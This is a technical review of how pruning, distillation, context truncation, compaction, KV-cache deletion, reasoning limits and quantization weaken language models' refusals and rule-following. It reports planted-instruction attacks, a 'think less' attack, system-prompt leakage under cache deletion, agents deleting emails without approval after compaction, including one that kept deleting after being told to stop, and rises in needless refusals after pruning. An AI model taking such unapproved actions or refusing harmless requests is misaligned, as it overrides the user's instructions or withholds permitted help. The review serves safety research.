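A model's safety behaviour can depend on a small share of its parameters, so two pruned copies of the same size can differ greatly in safety. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) tried to protect those parameters in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*. Their method builds on Probe Pruning, which selects the channels to skip separately for each batch of prompts. If the prompts resemble known harmful ones, their version keeps channels that matter for handling such prompts.

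At a pruning ratio of 0.3, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a refusal rate of 57% under the new method, 38% under ordinary Probe Pruning and 32% under random pruning. The abstract reports the gain over ordinary Probe Pruning as a relative improvement of 50%, which is an absolute difference of 19 percentage points. For Gemma-3-12B, the relative improvement over Probe Pruning was 13%.

The new method reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. The team measured how often a pruned copy accepted a request that the unpruned model had rejected.

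| Model and method | Wrongly accepted at ratio 0.15 | At ratio 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Probe Pruning | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, new method | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Probe Pruning | 5.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, new method | 5.0% | 9.2% |

The error is zero without pruning, by definition. Under ordinary Probe Pruning, nearly all of Llama's error therefore appeared by a pruning level of 0.15, while more of Qwen's appeared between 0.15 and 0.3. Two levels are too few to locate a threshold in either model, but they show that the curves have different shapes.

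Pruning can also make a model more cautious. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, removed about 3% of Mistral-7B's parameters, chosen to reduce unsafe output. Unsafe replies fell from 22.8% to 1.2%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 22.7% to 46.0%, and the model's general usefulness score fell from 8.07 to 7.13. So the share of parameters removed doesn't determine whether refusals will rise or fall.

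Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, propose spreading safety behaviour over more of the network. During training, their method switches off the neurons that contribute most to safe behaviour and rewards the model for preferring safe replies to harmful ones, so the model has to learn to use other neurons to refuse. The method switches the neurons off a few at a time, because switching them all off at once would damage the model's general ability and leave little safe behaviour to build on. At the end, it switches the original neurons back on, so that old and new ones both support refusal.

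The four models treated this way became harder to attack and kept most of their general ability. Needless refusals rose slightly in one model and stayed level or fell in the others, though the training data included prompts from the test used to measure them. A model with more widely spread safety behaviour could plausibly also survive pruning or rounding better, but the team tested deliberate attacks rather than ordinary compression.

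### Retraining after pruning

Developers often retrain a pruned model briefly to recover lost abilities, and the choice of retraining data can change how often the model refuses unsafe prompts as much as the pruning did. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole blocks, each containing an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The original models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts, and the pruned models refused 29% to 51%.

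These failures were easy to notice because scores for function calling and maths also fell to 7% or less of their original values in all four models. The team measured refusal at only one main level of pruning per model, but some extra tests suggest how quickly general ability disappeared. After losing one of its 16 blocks, Llama-3.2-1B kept at least 75% of its score on every skill except maths. After losing two, it made no correct function calls, and after losing four, it did no better than chance on five of six skills.

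The team then retrained each pruned model on replies written by its unpruned original. Before pruning removed seven of its 28 blocks, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Retraining on an even mix of tasks, including refusals, made it overcautious again, and it refused 59% of the harmless prompts. When the mix had no refusal examples, the retrained model refused 50% of the unsafe prompts and 6% of the harmless ones.

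Both retrained copies were missing the same blocks and both received a million tokens of final training, so the difference between them must come from the retraining data. SmolLM2-1.7B showed a similar difference, refusing 75% of unsafe prompts after the even mix and 43% after a different one.

### Distillation

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to make three smaller open models safer by training them on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, but mostly made them less safe. The training data were o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The smaller models had already had safety training. The test used 3,150 prompts from a separate collection, with GPT-4o as the judge, and o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of them. The table gives the share of unsafe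 answers.

| Student | Before | Trained on all the teacher's answers | Trained only on its simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increases for Gemma and Qwen appeared again when the team repeated the training with other random seeds, but Llama's increase could have been due to chance.

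About a third of the teacher's answers were borderline, meaning they were safe but discussed a sensitive subject or played along with part of a risky scenario. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the students learned to engage with such requests without learning where the teacher would stop. Removing the borderline answers made Llama and Qwen safer than they were at the start and reduced the damage to Gemma. Part of the improvement may have come from training on fewer examples. Removing these answers didn't restore the students' lost maths ability, so the safety loss and the ability loss probably have partly different causes.

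Harmless training data can also weaken refusals. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three students on Dolly-15k, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. The teachers had 7 to 9 billion parameters and the students 2 to 3 billion, with each pair from the same model family. The training minimised

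0.5 × (error on the reference answer) + 0.5 × (distance from the teacher's probabilities).

The team formatted the training data either as plain text or with a chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. They also trained control students on the same reference answers without a teacher. These are the shares of harmful requests that each student fulfilled after training with the chat template:

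| Student | Test | Before | Trained without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

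Training without a teacher did slightly more damage than distillation in three of the six rows. The teacher made a large difference only for Llama on HarmBench, where it added 17 points.

Distilled students trained on plain text were safer than those trained with the chat template on both tests in all three families. Distilled Gemma fulfilled 19.2% of SORRY-Bench requests when all its training examples were plain text, 38.9% when half used the chat template, 44.4% when 80% did, and 51.4% when all did. Gemma's safety declined gradually as the chat template's share grew, with no sign of a threshold.

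The large safety loss appeared only when both the teacher and the student used the chat template. Gemma fulfilled 18.3% of SORRY-Bench requests when only the student used it, and 16.9% when only the teacher did. These results don't fully support Budathoki and colleagues, who attribute the loss to the student's format. Using different formats for the teacher and student may produce a poor training signal, so the student changes less overall.

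### Is the smaller size to blame?

A distilled model may refuse less than its teacher because it has fewer parameters, learned from different data, or went through a different training process. Comparing only the teacher and the student can't separate these causes.

Both distillation studies avoid part of the problem by comparing each student with itself before distillation. The student's parameter count doesn't change, so a reduction in size can't explain the difference. Training must have caused it, though a small model may be easier to damage this way.

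Zhang and colleagues' results for larger students don't settle that last point. Unsafe answers rose by 8.4 points in Llama-2-13B and by 1.4 in the smaller Llama-3-8B. In the Gemma family the larger model did better, with a rise of 6.8 points at 12 billion parameters and 16.6 at 2 billion. But both pairs mix model generations. Only the Qwen3 pair comes from one generation, and there the rise was 2.6 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.85 at 14 billion. This is weak evidence that size helps, because it rests on two sizes and a difference of less than two points.

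A better experiment would train students of many sizes from one family, all with the same data and recipe, including one student as large as the teacher. Let T be the teacher's refusal rate, F the full-size student's and S a small student's. The total loss then splits into two parts:

T − S = (T − F) + (F − S).

The teacher and the full-size student have the same number of parameters, so T − F is the drop in refusal rate from training alone. F − S is the further drop from training a smaller student with the same recipe. If the teacher refused 95% of harmful requests, the full-size student 80% and the small student 75%, training would account for 15 of the 20 percentage points lost. Plotting S for many sizes would show whether refusals fall gradually as models shrink or drop suddenly below a certain size.

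No one appears to have published this experiment. Budathoki and colleagues included the control without a teacher but tested only one student size per family and no full-size student. Pruning studies need a similar control, the unpruned model retrained in the same way as the pruned one. Dhoka and colleagues retrained only pruned models, so their results show how much the retraining data matters but not how much damage from removing the blocks remains after retraining.

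## What happens when context or reasoning is cut short?

Shortening the context can remove a safety instruction in a single step, and a rule that is no longer in the input can't affect the model's next reply. No other reduction has such a clear mechanism for sudden failure, although failure rates averaged over many conversations tend to change gradually. Limiting reasoning makes some models easier to manipulate but barely changes how often they refuse openly harmful requests, and there is little evidence of a threshold for reasoning limits.

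### Dropping the oldest text

Suppose an assistant can read at most 8,000 tokens, and its software drops the oldest text once a conversation grows longer than that. The conversation opens with a 60-token rule, such as an instruction never to email anyone outside the company. Each turn (one question and its answer) adds 400 tokens. After 19 turns the total is 60 + 19 × 400 = 7,660 tokens, so the rule is still intact. Turn 20 brings the total to 8,060. The software starts cutting the rule when that turn passes its 340th token, and the rule is gone by the end of the turn.

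The model still has the last 20 turns in full, so its answers to the latest question may not get worse. Measuring answer quality would therefore not reveal the loss.

In this conversation the change is sudden, because the rule goes from complete to absent within 60 tokens. The software starts cutting the rule in turn 16 if turns are 500 tokens long, and in turn 27 if they are 300 tokens long. If users' turns varied between those lengths, the average rate of violations across many conversations would rise gradually from turn 16 to turn 27.

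In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested this kind of loss on nine tasks. Each began with a rule, continued with a long stretch of harmless work, and ended with a request that the rule forbade. None of the seven models broke a rule while the full history was visible. Agents broke the rule in 38% of sessions when the software dropped the oldest text, but in none when it kept the first turn along with the latest ones. AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building agents, has a buffer that keeps only recent messages. With that buffer, DeepSeek-V4 broke the rule in all 20 runs.

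A model that loses a rule falls back on its default behaviour, which may be harmless. With no rule, the seven models took the forbidden action only 47% of the time. Shortening the context is most dangerous for rules that exist only in the context. Summarising the history, which also loses rules, raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, but by only 6 for actions that safety training already discourages, such as revealing a customer's social security number.

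The position of the rule also matters. Some agent software always preserves the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it was in a memory entry, and 33 when a tool had returned it.

A rule that stays in the context window can still be hard for the model to use. For example, *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) found that 4-bit weights made models worse at retrieving facts from long inputs, and more so as the inputs got longer.

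### Summarising long histories

Many agents have a model summarise a long history and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, described a failure of this kind in a February 2026 post reproduced by Willison (2026). Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to suggest emails to archive or delete and to wait for approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue believes the summary left out the instruction. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

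The explanation is Yue's own, and it doesn't account for why the agent kept deleting after Yue sent several new messages telling it to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b. They told it not to act until the user said so. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software replaced it with a summary (compaction), and the user sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. These deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) whose summary left out the rule, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) whose summary kept it.

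Repeating the rule immediately after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, an error that restoring a missing rule may not correct.

In Chen's tests, compaction raised the violation rate from 0% to 30% on average. It stayed at 0% for GLM-5.1 and reached 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 sessions whose summary kept it, but did so in 38% of the 315 whose summary dropped it. (These counts include sessions with text planted to push the rule out.)

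GLM's good result came from its own summaries. GLM broke the company-specific rules in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from one written by DeepSeek. A safety test of the agent's model therefore doesn't cover a system in which another model writes the summaries.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled what the summaries contained. They gave five models simulated workplace tasks in which a forbidden action was possible but there was always a permitted way to finish. The models never took the forbidden action when the summary included the limits, but took it in 87% of runs when the summary left them out. Because the team chose what to omit, the 87% measures how often models break a rule that has been left out, not how often summaries omit rules. In a related experiment, urgent deadlines led to few violations as long as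 the limits remained visible.

### How quickly summaries lose rules

A summary usually either keeps a given rule or omits it, though a loose paraphrase can also drop an important condition. The share of rules kept can still fall gradually as summaries get shorter.

In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compress 20 sets of instructions written for real agents, using the summary prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Summaries limited to 50%, 25% and 10% of the original length kept 53%, 39% and 24% of the safety rules, respectively. The share of rules kept exceeded the share of text allowed at every limit, so these figures show a steady decline rather than the sudden drop the title suggests.

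Repeated compaction also removed rules gradually. When each round halved the length, 53% of the rules survived one round and 10% survived five. If every round had kept 53% of the remaining rules, only about 4% would have survived, so later rounds removed a smaller share on average. Before scoring the summaries, the team cut off any that exceeded the length limit, which may account for some of the missing rules.

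As Chen shortened the summary from 300 words to 15, rule survival fell from 88% to 23% and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Wang and colleagues varied the length of the history while the summaries stayed about the same size. On one set of tool-use histories, up to about 90% of rules survived at 10,000 tokens, and survival fell as the histories grew. At 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the rules, even with OpenClaw's prompt, which has a section for the user's constraints.

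Both teams reduced the losses by storing the rules outside the summary. Chen's method copies each rule back word for word after every compaction, which eliminated violations in the main tests and used about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect rules from the user's messages, which preserved more than 90% of them. This raised compliance from about 54% to 93–96% in multiple-choice tests of whether a model would then follow the rules.

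### Deleting cache entries

Software can also delete entries from the key-value cache instead of rounding them. If it does this after the model has processed the whole prompt, a rule may lose some of its tokens and keep others. The remaining entries can also carry some information about the deleted words, because the model computed them after reading those words. Cache deletion can therefore weaken a rule gradually, while truncation removes it outright.

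Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five methods of deleting parts of the KV cache on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each prompt began with a rule against revealing the operator's instructions, followed by those instructions. The team deleted different shares of the cache, asked each model to repeat its instructions, and measured how much of them appeared in the reply.

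Leakage was low with light deletion, rose sharply at higher levels, and fell again when very little of the cache remained. The final drop occurred because the model had lost too much of the protected text to repeat it, not because the rule was working again. The model still followed the ordinary instructions well at very high levels of deletion, so a test of those instructions would have missed the leak.

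The main cause was that the methods deleted more of the rule than of the other instructions. Suppose an 80-token rule comes before 120 tokens of instructions, and the cache has room for 100 tokens. A method that kept only the latest 100 tokens would delete the whole rule and just 20 tokens of the instructions. A method that kept the same proportion of each would keep 40 tokens of the rule and 60 of the instructions. When the team made the deletion methods do this, leakage fell and the models followed the ordinary instructions only slightly less well. When the rule came last, the models became worse at following the ordinary instructions much sooner.

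It is hard to know in advance which entries are safe to delete. *The risk of KV cache compression* (Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and Amo Alonso, 2026) proves that when a model's attention can pick out individual tokens precisely, a deletion method can reliably beat random sampling only if it uses information about future requests. For example, a rule about deleting emails may seem irrelevant while an agent reads thousands of messages, but become essential when the agent is about to delete one. A small average loss can hide such failures, as *Rethinking Key-Value Cache Compression Techniques for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) found for ordinary tasks.

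### Limiting reasoning

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested attacks on two models, o1-preview and o1-mini, varying how much the models reasoned before answering and how much effort the attacker made. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem despite a planted message meant to make it answer 42. On tasks like this, with a clear right answer, attacks often became less successful as the model reasoned more, and in many cases the success rate approached zero.

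The results were worse for harmful requests, where even human judges often disagreed about whether a reply broke the rules. Attackers could still find wordings that worked, and more reasoning did not reliably stop them.

At first, some attacks succeeded more often as reasoning increased. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that a model may need a minimum amount of computation to carry out the attacker's instructions. Cutting reasoning could therefore make a model safer at some levels of reasoning and less safe at others. Zaremba and colleagues also devised an attack called "think less", so an attacker may try to cut the reasoning short even if the operator doesn't.

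Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open models, with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached its budget, the software ended the reasoning and asked for a final answer. If the model stopped early, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue. These are approximate results at the smallest and largest budgets:

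| Test | Model | Text judged | Safe at 100 tokens | Safe at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring planted instructions | QwQ-32B | Final answer | 35% | 75% |
| Protecting a secret key | QwQ-32B | Final answer | 60% | 80% |
| Refusing harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | Final answer | 70% | 70% |
| Ignoring planted instructions | R1-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 90% | Below 20% |

In the first test, QwQ-32B lost about 40 percentage points when its budget was cut from 16,000 tokens to 100, a little over seven halvings. If the loss were spread evenly, each halving would account for about 5.5 points, so the total could be this large without a sudden drop at any threshold. Wu and colleagues describe resistance to planted instructions as generally improving with the budget. Refusal of harmful requests changed little at any budget in the models they tested.

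A cutoff could still cause a sudden failure on a single prompt if it ended the reasoning just before the model recalled the relevant rule. The average would fall sharply only if this happened on many prompts at about the same reasoning length, as in Verma's maths test. Commercial effort settings may also differ from these budgets, since a low setting may lead the model to reason more briefly instead of stopping partway through.

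The type of rule may explain why reasoning helped models resist planted instructions but not harmful requests. The prompts in the first test explicitly told the model to ignore instructions in the data, and more reasoning gave it more chance to notice and apply that rule. Harmful requests are often more ambiguous. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that extra reasoning helps most in models that already resist attacks well. If that is right, cutting reasoning could weaken resistance more in a well-protected model than in a weak one.

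### When more reasoning makes safety worse

Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning budgets helped only when they judged the final answer alone. When they judged the reasoning itself, results on every test got worse as the budget grew. In the harmful-request test, the share of safe results fell by 20 to 40 percentage points.

Their explanation is that every additional token is another chance to write something unsafe. If each token independently has the same probability p of being unsafe, the probability of at least one unsafe token in L tokens is

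1 − (1 − p)^L.

With p = 0.0001, the risk is about 1% after 100 tokens, 10% after 1,000 and 80% after 16,000. The formula has no threshold, since each extra token adds slightly less risk than the one before. But on a chart where each step along the horizontal axis multiplied the budget by ten, the risk would appear to rise suddenly after 1,000 tokens.

The harm depends on what appears in the reasoning and who can see it. An attacker can use a secret key as soon as they read it, but a planted instruction may do no harm if the model ignores it in the final answer. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the risk for models that use tools while they reason, because a harmful tool call can take effect before the model writes its answer.

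## Why can a small numerical error change a decision?

A numerical error changes a decision when it works against the option that originally scored highest and is larger than that option's margin. A tiny error can flip a near tie, but flipping a decision with a wide margin takes a much larger one. The number of decisions that flip at once depends on how their margins are distributed. This mechanism accounts for most of the gradual and moderate losses, but it can't explain the collapses in which a model loses nearly all its refusals.

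### The margin model

Suppose a model is about to begin its reply with either a refusal or an answer, and gives each option a score. The margin m is the refusal's score minus the answer's, so under greedy decoding the model refuses if m is positive. Rounding changes both scores, adding an error e to the margin. The model then refuses only if m + e is positive. If m is 4, for example, the refusal becomes an answer when e is below −4.

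To a first approximation, e is a sum over all the weights, where each weight contributes its rounding error multiplied by its effect on the margin. A sum of very many small, unrelated errors tends towards a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. If errors in both directions are equally likely, the curve is centred on zero. Let s be its standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the error. The probability of a flip is then

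P(flip) = P(e < −m) = Φ(−m/s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. For a margin of 4 and an error size of 2, this is Φ(−2), or 2.3%.

The probability in the formula is the share of flips to expect among many decisions with the same margin. For any one of those decisions, the model normally makes the same choice every time under greedy decoding, because the errors in a particular build are fixed.

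The table applies the formula to two groups of decisions. Both have an average margin of 4, and both receive errors of the same size.

| Error size s | Flips if every margin is 4 | Flips if margins are spread evenly from 0 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 15.9% | 19.5% |

When s doubles from 1 to 2, flips become about 700 times as common in the first group but only twice as common in the second. The flip rate rises steeply when margins are bunched together and almost in a straight line when they are evenly spread, as with the crossing points described at the start. The same rounding can therefore change one behaviour suddenly and another gradually.

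In Ferrara's version of this model, s doubles with each bit removed, so the three rows could stand for 4, 3 and 2 bits. Ferrara uses the model to explain why Qwen3.6-27B kept refusing harmful requests while its open-ended writing became more biased. If every refusal has a margin of at least five times s, no more than 0.00003% of refusals should flip. Removing another bit lowers that minimum to 2.5 times s, which raises the limit to only 0.6%. These limits don't apply to open-ended answers if many of their margins are near zero.

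This also explains why a rounded model often repeats the original model's mistakes. When a decision is close, rounding is most likely to switch the model to its second choice, which the original already chose sometimes. Jang and colleagues give this explanation for the errors of their customer-service agents. The number of wrong calls to each tool had a correlation of 0.97 between the original agent and the 4-bit agent.

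### A test on reward models

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested the formula on reward models, which score replies so that developers can train a chat model or pick the best of several answers. These models suit the test because the margin is easy to measure. It is the difference between two replies' scores, and a flip occurs when rounding the model changes which reply scores higher.

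The team rounded eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using four 4-bit methods. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of replies, rounding changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of decisions. Accuracy often changed little. With NF4, a common 4-bit format, the reward model built on Llama-3.2-1B changed 119 decisions, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, so its accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%.

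To test the formula fairly, Shewale and colleagues measured s on half of the pairs, as the standard deviation of the change in margin, and then predicted the flips in the other half. These are the results for NF4:

| Reward model built on | Accuracy change, all pairs | Flips predicted, held-out pairs | Flips observed, held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −2.08 points | 11.8% | 7.5% |
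| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.97 | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.44 | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.20 | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.03 | 7.3% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.90 | 5.2% | 2.1% |

The formula gets the broad pattern right but predicts too many flips in all 30 combinations of reward model and rounding method. Shewale and colleagues put the typical overestimate at 20% to 45% on a larger pool of comparisons, but it ranges from 26% to 147% in the 16 held-out results they list. They don't explain the overestimate. One possible reason is that close comparisons receive smaller errors than clear ones, while s averages over both.

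The margin was a much better guide than the formula's exact percentages. Between 89% and 100% of flips involved a margin smaller than twice s, a range the team calls the vulnerability window. In random pairs of one flipped and one unflipped RewardBench decision, the flipped one had the smaller margin 92.7% of the time. For estimating the overall flip rate on similar data, counting flips on 200 sample problems was more accurate than the formula, with an average error of 0.99 points compared with 2.35.

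Rounding error flipped fewer decisions in larger reward models because fewer of their decisions were close relative to the size of the error. Among the models built on Qwen3, the share of decisions that were this close fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% at 8 billion. The decline was steady, with no sudden drop at any size.

A smaller numerical error didn't always mean fewer flipped decisions. GPTQ, a method that uses sample text to reduce errors in each layer's output, left about a third as much error as plain rounding in the layers the team checked in the Llama-3.2-1B model. Yet it flipped 9.18% of decisions, compared with 7.04% for plain rounding. GPTQ is designed to reproduce the layer's output as a whole, without specially protecting the outputs that decide close comparisons.

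The formula was less reliable for generative judges, which are chat models that read two replies and answer "A" or "B". It predicted too few flips in two of six tests. For Qwen2.5-3B with plain 4-bit rounding, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Some judges flipped even when the margin was three to five times s, where a Gaussian error should almost never be large enough to change the decision. This matters for safety because a refusal, like a judge's verdict and unlike a reward score, depends on which token a chat model writes next.

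### When flips become harmful

Numerical errors that are as likely to flip a refusal as an answer can still reduce the number of refusals, if the model started with more refusals than answers. Suppose a model makes 1,000 close decisions about harmful requests, refusing 900 and answering 100. If rounding then flips 10% of each group, the model loses 90 refusals and gains 10, so its refusal rate on these requests falls from 90% to 82%.

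Shewale and colleagues found this imbalance among the close decisions of their reward models, where 68% to 84% of the original choices were correct. A wrong choice was typically 1.5 to 3 times as likely to flip as a correct one, but correct choices were so much more common that rounding usually did more harm than good on RewardBench.

The effect was clearest on problems designed to mislead the reward models. The team gave them 1,260 maths problems, each with one correct solution and three persuasive wrong ones. Plain 4-bit rounding caused 146 harmful changes and 54 helpful ones across four of the smaller models. The smallest was misled on 10.48% of problems, up from 5.87%. But NF4 made two reward models from another family harder to mislead, with 13 harmful changes and 41 helpful ones, so the direction of the effect in one family may not hold in another.

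Many flips also left the final answer unchanged. In a test of six pairs of reward models, each pair an original and its rounded version, every model chose the best of 64 solutions to each problem. The two models in a pair chose different solutions in 14.6% to 65.7% of problems, not counting ties, but their final answers differed in only 2.6% to 9.6%, because many of the competing solutions reached the same answer.

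### Evidence from other models

*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tests the formula on language models that fill in many tokens of a reply at once. Among token choices with a margin below 0.1, reducing weights and intermediate values to 4 bits flipped 47% in LLaDA and 51% in Dream. A balanced error should flip about half of near ties, so these rates show little sign that the error favored either direction. After the researchers fitted s to the data, the formula also matched the flip rate across all margins, with an average difference of 0.1 percentage points for LLaDA and 0.8 for Dream. This supports the shape of the curve, though fitting s made this test easier than the one on reward models.

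*Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) comes closest to reproducing the two groups in the worked example. Khan and Tiwari rounded Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text and a question and chooses among named options. On questions like those in its training data, only 4% of its margins were below 1. On public exam questions, which were much harder for it, 59% were. Rounding the model to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on the familiar questions and 21.4% on the exam questions. A safety test made only of clear-cut requests could likewise underestimate how often rounding changes decisions on harder ones.

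Numerical errors are less likely to change confident decisions, but they sometimes do. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), a decision model called Clef-flash gave its preferred option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions. Those questions accounted for all the decisions that changed in one 8-bit build, 98% in another, and 90% and 86% in two 4-bit builds. One of the 4-bit builds still changed 11 of the 18,125 decisions in which the original model had been at least 90% confident.

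*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* summarises the most relevant test for refusals, by Razan and Shivam (2026). They measured margins at the first token of a reply and compared real 4-bit rounding with random noise in the weights. The refusals that broke were the weakest, as the margin model predicts, but real rounding broke more of them than random noise did. This agrees with the results for generative judges and suggests that the formula may underestimate lost refusals.

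### Shrinking and shifting margins

Rounding may also change the average margin as well as scattering individual margins around it. A simple way to describe this is

new margin = c × m + b + e,

where c is the share of the old margin that remains, b is a shift that applies to every decision, and e is the balanced error as before. The probability of a flip becomes

P(flip) = Φ(−(c × m + b)/s).

If the margin is 4 and the error size is 2, errors flip 2.3% of decisions when margins neither shrink nor shift. Halving the margin or subtracting 2 from it raises this to 15.9%. Shrinking alone can never flip a decision, because half of a positive number is still positive, but a large enough shift can. Subtracting 6 leaves an average margin of −2 and flips 84% of decisions.

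In *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (August 2026), Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama propose that shrinking is the main effect. According to Khan and Tiwari, Wu and colleagues fitted this kind of line to 16 language models, usually found c below 1, and could predict flip rates from the fit. Khan and Tiwari ran the same analysis on Laya and found a downward shift instead.

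| Precision | Share of margin kept, c | Shift, b | Error size, s | Flips predicted | Flips observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 6 bits | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 5 bits | 1.01 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 4 bits | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| 3 bits | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 13.7% | 15.3% |

The 8-bit build used coarser scales than the others. Flips increased faster at low precision, but there was no sudden collapse, and the shift stayed much smaller than the typical margin on familiar questions.

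Results for the reward models were mixed. Plain 4-bit rounding shrank the smallest model's margins by about 40% on the trap questions, with almost no overall shift. But accounting for shrinking and shifting in the formula improved its predictions in only 17 of 30 combinations. *HiFA4* also reports smaller margins after 4-bit attention calculations, even on questions that the original and both 4-bit versions answered correctly. The paper doesn't separate shrinking from shifting.

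Rounding can reduce the leading option's margin even when it favours no particular wrong answer, because several options compete. Suppose two rivals are tied for second place, and each score receives an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The higher of the two rival scores will then be, on average, 0.56 above their original score. The leader's average score hasn't changed, so its margin falls by 0.56 on average. Language models choose among many thousands of tokens, so this effect could be substantial in close decisions, though none of these studies isolates it.

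The margin model works poorly for reductions other than rounding. When Khan and Tiwari deleted Laya's top four layers, the margin model predicted that 7.6% of decisions would flip, but only 0.4% did. The deletion had lowered most margins without scattering them as the model assumes. The margin model is therefore a poor guide to the pruning thresholds described earlier.

### Why balanced errors can't explain the largest drops

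A balanced error can flip at most half of the decisions with positive margins. As s grows, −m/s approaches zero, so the chance of a flip, Φ(−m/s), approaches one half. The error is then so much larger than the original preference that the choice between the two options is effectively random.

When Gemma-2-9B's cache went from 3 bits to 2, its lost refusals rose from 0.8% to 91.8%, well past this limit. If all its refusals had the same margin, 0.8% flips at 3 bits would mean a margin of 2.41 times s. Going to 2 bits widens the gap between rounding levels by a factor of 2.33, so the margin would be only 1.03 times the new error, and about 15% of refusals would flip. Any other mixture of positive margins predicts fewer flips. The cache error that Xu and colleagues measured grew by a factor of only about 1.5, which would flip about 5%.

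Xu and colleagues attribute Gemma's sharp drop to refusals with similarly narrow margins. Closely bunched margins make a curve steeper, as in the first worked group, but they can't take it past 50% if the errors are balanced. For Gemma to reach 91.8%, its average margin would have had to fall from 2.4 to about −3.2, in units of the 3-bit error. Something must have pushed its decisions towards compliance or broken the calculation that produced refusals.

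Rounding itself could push a model in a particular direction. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* found that the real 4-bit error shifted two small models in particular directions, while shuffled and random errors of the same size had an average effect close to zero. Outlier channels could also produce a consistent push in a cache, because they distort the same smaller channels for every prompt.

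An error can also change a reply at more than one point. If a refusal depended on three separate choices, and the error had turned each one into a coin toss, only one refusal in eight would remain. The 50% limit applies to a single choice between two outcomes, so a loss above 50% doesn't prove that the error was biased in one direction. But the model would already have to be so damaged that its original preferences barely mattered.

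### Weakened signals and broken computation

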